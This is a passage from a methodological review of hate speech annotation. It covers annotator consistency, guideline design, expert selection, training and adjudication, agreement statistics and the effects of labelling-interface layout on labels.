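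It might do better with many more annotators, or with posts about the annotators' own groups. The four broad traits also leave out politics and racist beliefs, which were much more strongly associated with ratings of anti-Black posts than race was. Still, the results give little support for asking a language model to label posts "as" a person of a certain age, race and gender. They also suggest that most lasting differences between annotators are individual.

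### The same annotator two weeks later

Annotators also sometimes give the same text different labels at different times. One crowdworker interviewed by Hettiachchi and colleagues said that on some days they might choose "non-hate speech" because the whole world seemed too sensitive.

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, measured how often annotators change their labels when they see the same posts again. They recruited native German speakers who were fluent in English and asked them to label 96 posts, half in German and half in English, as hateful or not. Two to eight weeks later, the same people labelled the posts again. The researchers analysed the 22 annotators who finished both rounds and correctly labelled all the clear-cut examples used as attention checks.

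When annotators labeled a post again, they gave it the same label 74.5% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.49. Two different annotators agreed 64.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.29. Annotators therefore contradicted their own earlier label about 70% as often as they contradicted someone else's.

Individual annotators' consistency ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. The lowest figure is far worse than guessing, so that person may have mixed up the two answers in one of the rounds. Without that person, the average would be about 77%. Waiting longer than two weeks didn't seem to make people less consistent, though 22 annotators are too few to be sure.

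Annotators were slightly more consistent when a post changed language between the first and second labelling, repeating their label for 76.9% of those posts and 72.3% of the rest. About a third of the annotators showed the reverse. The researchers had expected the change to reduce consistency, because earlier work had found that people make different moral choices in a foreign language and feel the force of swear words less. The study found no sign that working in a second language makes labels less stable, at least among fluent speakers reading careful translations.

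This inconsistency limits what any lasting trait can explain. If a person's two labels for the same post correlate at about 0.5, only about half of the variation in single labels is stable. That half includes all lasting differences between posts and between annotators, such as how offensive a post is, how strict a person is and how their beliefs affect their labels on certain topics. The other half depends on mood, attention or chance, and no questionnaire about race or politics could predict it. This unstable variation also weakens the correlations researchers observe, especially when they use single ratings, as Sap and colleagues did in their second study.

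How often annotators change their labels depends on the task. These annotators had a one-sentence definition and two examples, and many of the posts concerned American news stories that Europeans might not know. Their majority vote was more stable than their individual labels, staying the same for 88.4% of the posts. In the only similar study Abercrombie and colleagues knew of, closely supervised experts relabelled abusive language with a kappa of 0.89.

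## What written guidelines change

Written guidelines can settle questions that annotators would otherwise answer for themselves, such as whether friendly swearing is toxic, but they can't do much about an annotator's mood. Whether researchers should want guidelines to settle such questions depends on what the labels are for.

### Recording opinions or applying a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own judgement so that the labels record the range of views. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one written standard and set their own view aside.

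A platform that wants to know which posts its users find hateful needs descriptive labels. It should recruit annotators who resemble its users, collect dozens or hundreds of answers per post, and keep them all. Disagreement is then part of the result, so a low kappa doesn't mean the labels are bad. But it is hard to tell a sincere difference of opinion from a careless click.

A platform that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, which apply a single standard set out in written guidelines. When annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the researchers can correct either problem. Anybody who reads the guidelines can also see which standard the labels follow and object to it. However, Röttger and colleagues warn that the chosen standard may ignore minority views if marginalised people have no part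 in choosing it. Guidelines also never cover every post, so annotators still use their own judgement for some.

Röttger and colleagues argue that most earlier datasets neither survey opinion nor reflect one consistent standard, and therefore serve no clear use. The Davidson coders, for example, had a definition, but it depended partly on the speaker's intent. Their labels are a poor survey of opinion, because usually only three people judged each tweet, with a definition in front of them, and the coders didn't consistently apply one standard either. The paper makes the same criticism of Waseem and Hovy's dataset despite its eleven criteria, because several of them call for an opinion, for instance about which hashtags are "problematic".

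"No clear use" is too strong for posts that almost everyone would label the same way. According to the paper itself, annotators can agree very well on clear cases even with minimal guidelines. The argument is stronger for borderline posts, where someone using the dataset can't tell whether a label reflects a rule or just the opinions of two out of three annotators.

Some answers are better than others even when researchers ask annotators for their opinions. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hate Speech Criteria* that the bias against African American English that Sap and colleagues found would still be a problem in a descriptive dataset, unless the researchers were studying that bias. An annotator who takes "his ass" for an insult has misunderstood the tweet, and including that mistake doesn't improve a survey of opinions about hate speech.

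### Short definitions and detailed rules

Two experiments tested whether written instructions make annotators agree. The earlier one, *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017), used German tweets about the refugee crisis. The researchers found tweets by searching for hashtags that could be used in an insulting way, and put 20 of them in an online survey, which 56 people completed. They randomly assigned people to one of two versions. In one, 25 people saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, while in the other, 31 people saw no definition. Everyone answered whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was.

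Agreement was very low whichever version people saw. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions, and the definition didn't consistently raise it. The researchers, who knew the published definitions well, had managed an alpha of only 0.38 when they labelled the wider collection themselves. The definition did change one of the answers:

| | With Twitter's definition | Without a definition |
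|---|---|---|
| Tweets called hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Tweets that Twitter should ban | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Average offensiveness (1 to 6) | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Only the difference in bans was statistically significant. People who saw the definition gave the same answer to the first two questions 96.4% of the time, and Ross and colleagues suggest that they had aligned their own opinions with it. A simpler explanation may be that Twitter's definition was a prohibition, beginning "You may not promote violence", so anyone who decided that a tweet met it had just read that Twitter didn't allow such tweets. People who didn't see the definition evidently thought that a tweet could be hate speech and still be allowed.

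The definition had little effect on which tweets seemed hateful. The share of people who called each tweet hate speech had a correlation of 0.895 between the two groups.

Röttger and colleagues added a group with much more detailed instructions. They randomly divided 60 British crowdworkers into three groups of 20, and every worker labelled the same 200 tweets from the Davidson data as hateful or not hateful.

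| Group | Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel that this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | Is it abusive, and aimed at a protected group or at someone for belonging to one? | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Does it meet the criteria in these detailed guidelines? | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The workers with the short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal opinion, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Both groups were probably judging the posts in much the same way, although the researchers had asked only the first to be objective.

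A different mix of labels doesn't explain the high kappa, because the figures in the table imply that the less common label made up about 20% of answers in the first two groups and 17% in the third. The original coders had labeled half of these tweets hateful by majority vote, so none of the three groups came close to reproducing the original labels.

Both experiments fit the view that a short definition does little to improve agreement, while detailed rules can improve it a lot. A definition of one or two sentences leaves words such as "attack" and "abusive" open to interpretation. Ross and colleagues give the example "the refugees will live off our money", which is clearly a generalisation and perhaps unfair, but may or may not be an attack. A strict reader and a lenient one can label it differently and both believe they are following the definition. With a detailed rule, all annotators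 can label that type of post the same way. Such rules may work especially well on the Davidson tweets, which all came from one list of search terms, if the same few kinds of usage keep recurring.

The experiments are too small to show how much detail usually helps. Ross and colleagues used 20 tweets on a single heated topic and didn't test detailed rules. Röttger and colleagues tested only one set of detailed rules, and another set might do worse. They also chose tweets on which the original coders had split two to one, so agreement had more room to improve than in an ordinary sample, where most posts are clear.

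Teams that labelled larger datasets with detailed guidelines also report fairly high agreement. For *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks* (2023), two researchers and a lexicographer revised their guidelines until alpha reached 0.80. Hired annotators then labelled the full dataset, with an average of 0.71. *HateDay* (2024) describes a team that made its annotators repeat a 100-post trial until alpha reached 0.7. The ten law students who worked for Luo and colleagues reached 0.62 in their first round. But a team that revises its guidelines or repeats a trial until agreement passes a threshold is bound to report a high figure, and some of the agreement comes from practice.

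### Length, content and examples

Detailed guidelines are usually long, but their length may not be why they work. The best evidence comes from a different task, judging bias in news articles. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 Americans each rate six articles for four types of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For each type, the researchers wrote short and long definitions of three different concepts and assigned each participant one definition at random.

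The concept used in the definition changed the ratings for all four types, most of all for "linguistic bias". For that type, the average rating was 3.77 when the definition was about biased word choice, 3.40 when it was about grammar that hides who did something, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. The definition's length affected ratings only for this type, with averages of 3.50 for the long versions and 3.24 for the short ones. For three of the four types, definitions mattered most for articles with middling scores.

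Even people with the same definition often disagreed. Agreement (alpha) was 0.35 for short definitions and 0.40 for long ones, and only 0.17 for linguistic bias. The concept accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings of linguistic bias and about 1% or less of the variation for the other types. Different definitions therefore shifted the average rating without making people agree on individual articles.

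These results are compatible with the 0.78 that Röttger and colleagues found. The long definitions explained the same concept at greater length and with more examples, but deliberately left out borderline cases and counterexamples, which detailed rules for hate speech are supposed to resolve. Participants also rated the statement "In my opinion, this article contains [category] bias", which invites a personal view. The study is good evidence that extra explanation alone adds little, at least for news bias, but it provides little evidence about rules that decide particular cases.

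Examples in the instructions can have unintended effects. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets, mostly for question answering, in which crowdworkers wrote items rather than labelling existing ones. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed one dominant pattern, and so did about 61% of the items workers then wrote. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples began with "What is the name", as did about 59% of the workers' questions. When workers wrote new questions for two of the datasets without seeing any examples, the dominant pattern became much less common.

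The study applies most directly to hate speech datasets for which annotators write the posts. None of its workers labelled toxic speech, so it doesn't show that examples bias toxicity labels, though they plausibly could. If every example of hate speech in the guidelines contains a slur, annotators may start looking for slurs and miss polite hostility.

One precaution is to include near misses. *HateModerate* (2023), a dataset that matches hateful posts to individual moderation rules, showed annotators, for each rule, posts that did not break it. For a rule against sexual cursing, one such post was an angry complaint about immigrants.

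### Which disagreements a rule can settle

Clearer rules help only with some kinds of disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes. Annotators may misunderstand the task, which calls for better instructions and checks. They may read an ambiguous policy in different ways, which calls for clearer wording. Or they may hold different values, in which case somebody has to decide how to take those values into account.

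The researchers looked for these causes in 350 chatbot conversations from one of the DICES datasets, each rated by 123 people. For each person, they fitted simple rules that predicted when that person would call a conversation unsafe, and compared them with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some people seemed to object to what the user had written, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, a case the policy didn't clearly cover.

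The method can show where two people's labels differ, but the researchers still have to interpret why. Someone who marks a mild reply to a hateful user as unsafe may have misread the task or think the reply was too mild. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and differing values are hard to separate, because making a policy clearer often means choosing between values.

*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes a German dataset for which annotators wrote posts intended to fool a hate speech classifier. After 208 disagreements in the first round, the researchers revised their guidelines. One new rule counted migrant groups as protected only if they had a history of marginalisation or discrimination in German-speaking countries. This gives annotators a firmer basis for deciding, but someone who thinks every migrant group deserves protection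 would have reason to object.

Written guidelines also leave some disagreements unresolved. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky and initially disagreed on 31 posts in a random sample. They settled 21 of these through discussion, which also led to clearer guidelines, and a third annotator decided the other 10. With the clearer guidelines, the first two still disagreed on 163 of the posts that Bluesky had moderated and 120 that were close to those. Most of these disagreements involved rudeness, intolerance or threats.

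### Agreement on a bad rule

A written rule can increase agreement among annotators while making their labels less valid, meaning that the labels are worse at capturing what they are supposed to capture. This can happen because agreement measures only how consistently annotators apply a standard.

In an invented set of 100 posts, 20 use a slur to attack someone, 20 use the same slur in a friendly, reclaimed way, and 60 are harmless and contain no slur. Under the first version of the guidelines, two annotators have to decide whether the slur is an attack. They both label 16 of the attacks hateful and disagree on the other four. They both label four of the reclaimed uses hateful and eight harmless, and disagree on the other eight. Each annotator chooses "hateful" in half of the disagreements. They agree on all the posts without a slur.

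Raw agreement is 88%. Each annotator has called 26 posts hateful, which gives a chance agreement of 61.5% and a kappa of 0.69.

The second version is simpler, with any post that contains the slur counting as hate speech. Both annotators can follow it perfectly.

| Rule | Raw agreement | Kappa | Attacks missed by each annotator | Harmless posts flagged by each annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the slur is an attack | 88% | 0.69 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 (10%) |
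| Any use of the slur is hate speech | 100% | 1.00 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 80 (25%) |

Kappa rises to 1, but the false positive rate more than doubles and each annotator's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. All the false positives are posts that use the slur in a friendly way, and the people who wrote them will often belong to the group that the rule was meant to protect.

The blanket rule catches every attack, and a cautious platform might accept the false positives. But kappa doesn't measure whether catching every attack justifies them. One way to check is to ask members of the group about posts that the rule flags, although Chance and colleagues found that group members often disagree too.

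Actual policies often fall between these two versions. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads allows people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way if their intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta "may remove" the post. An annotator who sees only the text often can't tell what the intention is, and "may remove" doesn't specify which label to choose in that case.

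### Turning a definition into questions

Researchers can make guidelines more precise by breaking the definition into yes-or-no questions. Khurana and colleagues propose that researchers first decide five things: which groups the definition protects, whether it also protects socially dominant groups, whether it matters who is speaking, how the text must refer to the group, and what harm it might cause. Researchers can leave any of these open, but they should do so deliberately. None of the 20 English datasets the paper reviews had a rule about the speaker, though whether a slur is reclaimed often depends on who says it.

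As an illustration, the researchers turned Dutch hate speech law into questions for annotators, who would apply them to texts that contain some form of abuse. In shortened form, they are:

1. Is the target a group defined by race, religion or philosophy of life, gender, hetero- or homosexuality, or disability, or a member of one?
2. Does the text refer to the group explicitly, through a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur?
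3. Does it incite violence, hatred or discrimination? If so, it is hate speech.
4. If it only insults the group, is the group defined by something on the list other than gender? If so, it is hate speech.

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the text isn't hate speech. According to a note, dominant groups count too, so annotators don't have to decide this for themselves. If a politician or artist is speaking in the course of their work, annotators record that and leave its legal significance to a judge.

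A post calling all Muslims idiots and a post calling all women idiots both pass the first two questions. If neither incites anything, only the first counts as hate speech under the fourth question. Two annotators with opposite views on sexism should reach the same answers, and a reader can see which question separates the posts. Khurana and colleagues themselves call the exclusion of gender debatable.

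The same method works for descriptive annotation. To find out which groups people regard as possible victims of hate speech, researchers can remove the list from the first question and keep the other questions. If annotators then disagree on the first question, the researchers know the disagreement is about the target, not about whether the text incites violence.

Some of the questions still require judgement. "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both call for violence, but they aren't equally serious. A remark that female comedians aren't funny may do much more harm coming from the head of a comedians' union than from someone with few followers. Khurana and colleagues recommend explaining, with examples, how severe a statement has to be, but they didn't test whether their questions improve agreement.

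### Recording which rule applies

Even if annotators follow detailed rules, most datasets keep only the final class, such as "hate speech". Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, propose recording the rules that apply to each post and working out the class afterwards:

ordinary annotation: post → class

guideline-centred annotation: post → applicable rules → class

In the second version, annotators only select which rules apply, without seeing the classes. A fixed table then turns each rule into a class. For "Women are pigs", an annotator might select a rule about dehumanising comparisons, which one project's table converts to "sexist" and another's to "hate speech".

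When annotators record which rules they applied, researchers can see and discuss differences that an ordinary agreement score misses. Two annotators may both call a post hateful, one because of a slur and the other because of a threat, and the score would count this as full agreement. Researchers can also reuse the annotations with a different table. If one platform bans all insults against groups and another bans only threats, a single round of annotation can supply labels for both, as long as the rules cover everything relevant to either platform's policy.

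Ruggeri and colleagues propose hiding the classes so that annotators can't choose a class first and then look for a rule to justify it. Their belief that this will work seems too optimistic. Most people could guess what will happen to a post once they select a rule about slurs, and anyone who wants the post removed can still pick a rule that appears to forbid it. The researchers report no experiment, and they expect annotation to take longer, at least at first.

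Matching posts to rules is also difficult. For *HateModerate*, one annotator matched each post to a rule, and between one and seven others checked the match. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.52. The team removed a post if anyone rejected its match, so the final dataset contains mostly clear examples and is less useful for studying borderline ones.

### When the policy changes

A record of the rules is most useful when the rules change. On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it "hateful conduct" (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). The new version allows users to describe others as mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. Meta still prohibits Holocaust denial and blackface (Fortune, 2025). Meta publishes a marked-up comparison of the versions, so readers can check how the rules for particular kinds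 of post have changed.

| Post | Public policy before | Public policy after |
|---|---|---|
| Calls gay people mentally ill | Banned | Allowed |
| Calls followers of a religion mentally ill | Banned | Banned |
| Argues that women shouldn't serve in the military | Banned as economic exclusion | Allowed |
| Compares an ethnic group to insects | Banned | Banned |
| Refers to transgender people as "it" | Banned | No longer listed |
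| Says "I hate" followed by a protected group | Banned as contempt | No longer listed, but the introduction still mentions contempt |

The last two cases are uncertain. The Independent points out that the public policy only summarises the far more detailed rules that Meta's moderators use, which the company usually keeps secret. Meta may have deleted an example from the summary and still tell its moderators to remove such posts. An outside researcher who labels posts using the public text may therefore apply a different standard from Meta's.

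Labels made under Meta's 2024 rules remain valid for those rules after the revision. But a classifier trained on them will continue to apply the old policy, and a new classifier that follows the revised policy will lose marks on a test set with the old labels. Descriptive labels don't depend on Meta's policy, though people's opinions may also change over the years.

If a dataset stores only the label "hate speech", somebody has to reread every post with that label to find the ones that the revision affects. A simple search can find them if the dataset stores both the rule that each post broke and the group it targeted, such as "insult about mental health" and "target: sexual orientation". The rule alone wouldn't be enough, because the same insult is still a violation when its target is a religion. The German team faced a small version of this problem after revising its own guidelines. *Improving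 Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* explains that an expert went back through the first round's posts, recorded the group that each one targeted, and adjusted the labels group by group.

Recording which rule each post matched helps much more when a policy becomes looser than when it becomes stricter. If a platform lifts a ban, the affected posts are among those that annotators matched to that ban. If it bans something new, the affected posts are probably among those that matched no rule, which are usually far more numerous and have no recorded rule to search by. New exceptions can also make the affected posts hard to find. For example, Meta allows some gender-based cursing about a romantic break-up, but a dataset that records only "cursing" doesn't show which posts are about break-ups.

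A classifier also has to keep up with policy changes. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that compares each new post with a library of labelled cases and chooses its label by a vote among the most similar ones. When the policy changes, moderators edit the library instead of retraining the model, though somebody still has to decide how the new policy applies to the cases in it. The researchers tested the system on 50,000 posts, including 10,000 whose labels changed with the policy.

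Such updates are possible only if a dataset identifies the version of the policy behind its labels. The annotators for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) applied Twitter's hateful conduct policy as it stood when the researchers collected the tweets. Later users of the labels can compare that policy with the current one to see which rules have changed.

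## Choosing, training and supporting annotators

Two teams can apply the same guidelines and still produce different labels because their annotators have different knowledge, training or labelling interfaces.

### Activists and crowdworkers

*Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) compared how two groups labelled the same tweets for racism and sexism. The first group were feminist and anti-racist activists, whom Waseem treated as experts, and the second were CrowdFlower workers with no particular background.

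The crowdworkers were more likely than the activists to label a tweet as hate speech. Their labels matched the activists' better on tweets where all the crowdworkers agreed than on tweets decided by a majority vote, so the two groups differed mostly over tweets that the crowdworkers also disagreed about.

One plausible explanation is that people who don't know how a term is used treat any use of it as offensive. Menini and colleagues similarly found that workers who saw tweets without their context relied heavily on swear words. An activist who has read a lot of sexist abuse may find it easier to recognise a joke or a quotation.

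Waseem also trained classifiers on each set of labels, and those trained on the activists' labels performed better. This doesn't prove that the activists were right, because there was no neutral set of labels to compare both groups with. The activists also labelled more tweets harmless, and a score averaged over all tweets tends to rise when one class dominates. The problem with dialect also remained. As described earlier, a classifier trained on the activists' labels called black-aligned tweets sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

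### What counts as an expert

Choosing activists as annotators partly means choosing a standard, because people who campaign against sexism bring their own view of what counts as sexist as well as their knowledge. But the studies of annotators' beliefs found that crowdworkers have viewpoints too, so a project that hires whoever is available also chooses a standard without knowing what it is.

Some labels depend on facts and others on values. In *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, de Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018) labelled sentences from Stormfront, a white nationalist website. In one, a poster told readers where they could probably find "hoax of the 20th century" for free. Anyone who doesn't know that the phrase refers to Holocaust denial will take this for a harmless tip about a book. The same annotators couldn't settle whether an objective fact that damages a group's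 honour can be an attack. That question depends on values, so knowing more about white nationalism wouldn't have answered it.

Waseem's comparison can't separate knowledge from viewpoint, because the activists probably differed from the crowdworkers in both. Giving some crowdworkers a glossary that explains the slurs and references, but not how to label them, could help separate the two. If their labels moved towards the activists', knowledge would explain at least part of the difference. Any remaining gap would more likely reflect viewpoint, though a glossary can't replace years of experience.

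Other projects use "expert" for lawyers, researchers or members of a targeted group, but people in these groups do not reliably agree with one another. The legal experts who judged tweets under Greek law had an average kappa of 0.19, and the experts in Schouten's study agreed no more than trained students did. It is more useful to ask what an annotator has to know for a particular task than whether they are an expert.

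For many languages, annotators need to know local usage. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025), in *AfriHate*, collected tweets in 15 African languages and hired native speakers to label them, partly because the usual crowdsourcing sites have no annotators for these languages. Even native speakers may not know how a word is used in another region. The Hausa word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a team of only northerners might miss the insult.

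*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "context experts" for the eight people who labelled Facebook posts from before Myanmar's 2020 election. All were native Burmese speakers living in the country. The researchers' partners in Myanmar advertised for volunteers on political Facebook pages, and the project manager interviewed applicants about political issues and their computer skills. Before labelling began, three of the context experts reviewed 128 Burmese terms from Hatebase and removed 56 that would have brought in too many harmless posts, which few outsiders could have done. But Burmese is the language of the country's majority, and much of the hate speech that led to violence there was aimed at the Rohingya minority, so annotators can know what a slur means without belonging to the group it targets.

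### The training cycle

Training usually starts with draft guidelines and a pilot round. For the Stormfront dataset, three of the researchers labelled 1,144 sentences as hate, not hate or "skip". A pilot can also expose problems with the posts. Muhammad and colleagues found that most of their Hausa tweets were harmless, even though they had collected them by searching for abusive keywords. For Hausa and several other languages, they therefore had annotators pick out likely hateful or abusive tweets before the main labelling.

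The annotators then discuss their disagreements. In the Burmese project, two people independently labelled the same 100 posts each day for four days. After each batch, they talked through their differences on a call with a facilitator who was an expert in Myanmar's politics. *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022) describes a simpler version, in which all the annotators labelled the same set of articles and received feedback before starting the real task.

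The discussion often leads the researchers to revise the guidelines. De Gibert's team was labelling single sentences and found that some were hateful only in combination. In one post, the writer described two gay Black men holding hands, called it great, and then explained that this meant two Black people wouldn't have children. The team added a fourth label for such sentences. Revisions can also come from people outside the team. Lawyers in Yangon told Nkemelu and colleagues to list every protected characteristic instead of giving a few examples, and to separate attacks on a politician's identity from attacks on the politician's decisions.

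Many projects also test or screen annotators before the main round, as Wulczyn and colleagues did with ten questions. The quality of such a test depends on its answer key, which usually comes from the researchers. A test made up of clear cases removes people who are careless or haven't read the guidelines, but adding borderline posts may also remove careful people who disagree with the researchers. Asking candidates which rule they applied would help to distinguish these careful people from the others.

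Annotators should work independently in the main round, since agreement means little if they have already compared answers. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as "hate", "offensive" or "neutral" under Twitter's policy. The 36 annotators worked in 12 groups, one for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and each person labelled about 45,000 tweets.

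To catch inattentive annotators, the researchers hid four known examples in every batch of 2,500 tweets. Two were hate speech from existing datasets, and two came from other categories, such as scams. An annotator who missed any of them had to redo the whole batch.

This check gives annotators a strong incentive to pay attention, but it is a weak test of skill. About 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, or roughly seven in an ordinary batch. An annotator who recognised half of all hate speech would still catch both hidden examples a quarter of the time. The check also detects only misses, so someone who labelled far too many tweets hateful could pass every time.

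The last step is adjudication, in which somebody settles the remaining disagreements. In the Twitter project, the annotators discussed tweets that had no majority label. The paper's first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had labelled hateful and corrected the label where necessary. This makes the labels more consistent, but one researcher's reading of the policy influences the hate labels in all eight languages. The review also can't recover hate speech that all three annotators missed.

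For the Danish tweets in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, the team assessed disagreements together, and the person leading the data collection settled any that remained. For most of the English tweets, the researchers took a majority vote and dropped those with three-way ties, which reduced the set from 5,839 pairs of posts to 5,199. Dropping ties avoids giving one person the final say but removes the hardest tweets from the test set.

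### Agreement before and after

Few projects report agreement both before and after this process.

| Project | Measure | Before discussion | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront sentences | Fleiss' kappa | 0.607 | 0.632 |
| Burmese posts | Raw agreement | 68.75% | 93% |
| AfriHate | Free-marginal kappa | Not reported | 0.46 to 0.81 by language |
| Twitter moderation | Fleiss' kappa | Not reported | 0.50 |
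| English and Danish comments | Alpha for hate | Not reported | 0.46 and 0.58 |

None of these is a controlled comparison. If nobody measured agreement before training, a kappa of 0.50 afterwards can't show whether training helped. The two Stormfront scores come from different sentences, and the second round had an extra category. Raw agreement hardly changed, at 91.03% and 90.97%. These annotators had written the guidelines together but still disagreed about what an attack was and whether insulting one person while mentioning their skin colour or religion attacks the whole group.

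The Burmese result is much less impressive once one looks at the labels. The annotators answered "yes, hate speech" 36% of the time in the first round, 6% after one discussion, and 5% in the fourth round. The researchers had shuffled the posts, so the later batches were probably not much less hateful than the first, and the annotators had instead become far more reluctant to say yes.

This reluctance also raised chance agreement. From the number of yes answers each person gave, it averaged about 59% within the pairs in the first round and 90% in the fourth:

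first round: κ ≈ (0.69 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.24

fourth round: κ ≈ (0.93 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) ≈ 0.3

Correcting for chance therefore removes most of the 24-point rise. Nkemelu and colleagues avoided kappa because it can be zero even when two people nearly always agree, but raw agreement overstates the improvement when the share of yes answers changes this much. The new threshold may well have been right, since the guidelines excluded ordinary criticism of the government or the army, and annotators may have counted such posts as hateful at first.

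The AfriHate scores need a similar correction. Muhammad and colleagues used a free-marginal kappa, which assumes that annotators answering by chance would choose each category equally often, however common each label is. Twi scored 0.75 and Kinyarwanda 0.81, but 84% of the Twi tweets were labelled "abusive", while the Kinyarwanda labels were more evenly mixed. If the annotators' individual answers had the same mix as the final labels, an ordinary Fleiss' kappa would be about 0.4 for Twi and 0.8 for Kinyarwanda. The researchers attribute some of the high scores to the way they selected tweets before labelling, so the scores can't be credited to training alone.

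### Learning the rules or the leader's view

Discussion can raise agreement in several ways. It can clear up misunderstandings, for instance when one annotator explains a slur that the other didn't know. It can also teach annotators what the project leader thinks. If the leader always treats complaints about immigrants as hateful, annotators will soon learn to do the same, even if the guidelines contain no such rule. Some annotators may also give in to a confident partner or to whoever is paying them.

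The usual agreement score rises in all these cases. The Burmese annotators had to confirm their results with the facilitator after each batch, to stop a pair from being consistently wrong together. This may have worked, but it also exposed every pair to the facilitator's opinions.

A better design would include a control group that labels the same practice posts without discussing them, because practice alone may help. Röttger and colleagues got a kappa of 0.78 from detailed guidelines without group discussion, so annotators don't always need discussion to agree. The other annotators would train in separate teams, using the same guidelines but led by people with different views. Afterwards, everyone would privately label the same new posts.

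Suppose kappa within each team rises from 0.45 to 0.75. If kappa between members of different teams also rises to about 0.75, the discussions probably taught people to apply the shared rules. If it stays at 0.45, each team has learned its own leader's habits. Higher agreement between teams still wouldn't prove that the labels were right, since all the teams could be following the same bad rule. People outside the project should therefore check a sample.

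Detecting suppressed dissent requires another test. Researchers could record each person's answer before the meeting and ask for it again in private a few weeks later. Someone who was persuaded should keep the answer agreed at the meeting, while someone who merely gave in may return to their original one. Abercrombie and colleagues found that people often change their labels for no apparent reason, so the control group is useful here too. None of the projects described above ran such a test.

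### The layout of the screen

How a question appears on screen can influence even well-trained annotators. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested this on 3,000 tweets from the Davidson data. They randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers to one of five layouts, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout. Everyone read the same tutorial, which gave definitions adapted from Davidson's, along with several examples. One example was the tweet about the "racist" name Redskins that most of the original coders had mislabelled, with an explanation of why it wasn't hate speech. Unlike the original coders, these workers could label a tweet both hateful and offensive.

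| Layout | "Hate speech" | "Offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| For each tweet, hate speech first, then offensive | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| For each tweet, offensive first, then hate speech | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Workers applied each label least often when both options shared a screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common because it needs the fewest clicks. Workers could tick both boxes, but some may have ticked one and moved on. Seeing the options together may also have made them focus on the difference between the two. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers say in hindsight that they should have included a version with the options in reverse order.

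The largest gap in hate speech labels, between 26.8% and 33.5%, is unlikely to be chance. The smaller gaps are less certain. Kern and colleagues report a t-value of 5.93 for the difference between 29.6% and 28.2%, where values above about 2 usually count as significant. But with around 9,000 answers in each group, a simple calculation that treats every answer as independent gives only about 2. Answers from the same person aren't independent, and accounting for this would normally weaken the result further. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found a larger effect of question order: 46.6% of tweets were labelled hate speech when the hate speech question came first, and 39.3% when it came second.

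Majority labels also differed between layouts, with an alpha of 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Some of this disagreement came from using different annotators, because two groups of three people would disagree on many tweets even with the same layout. Repeating one of the layouts with a sixth group would have shown how much they disagree in that case.

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate BERT model on the labels from each layout and tested all five on the combined labels. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive and negative examples. For offensive language, it ranged from 77.2% for the single-screen layout to 80.2% for the layout that asked about offence first for each tweet. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. AUC for hate speech ranged only from 0.79 to 0.81, which suggests that layout had little effect on how well the models ranked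 tweets.

Models did not do best on test labels from the layout they were trained on, as they should have if each layout had led models to learn a different idea of hate speech. The layout seems to have changed how readily annotators said yes more than which kinds of tweet they considered hate speech. A classifier trained on more "yes" labels may still flag more posts. The models' predictions for hate speech agreed with an alpha of 0.75 to 0.84, so some tweets would get a different decision depending on the layout used to collect the training labels.

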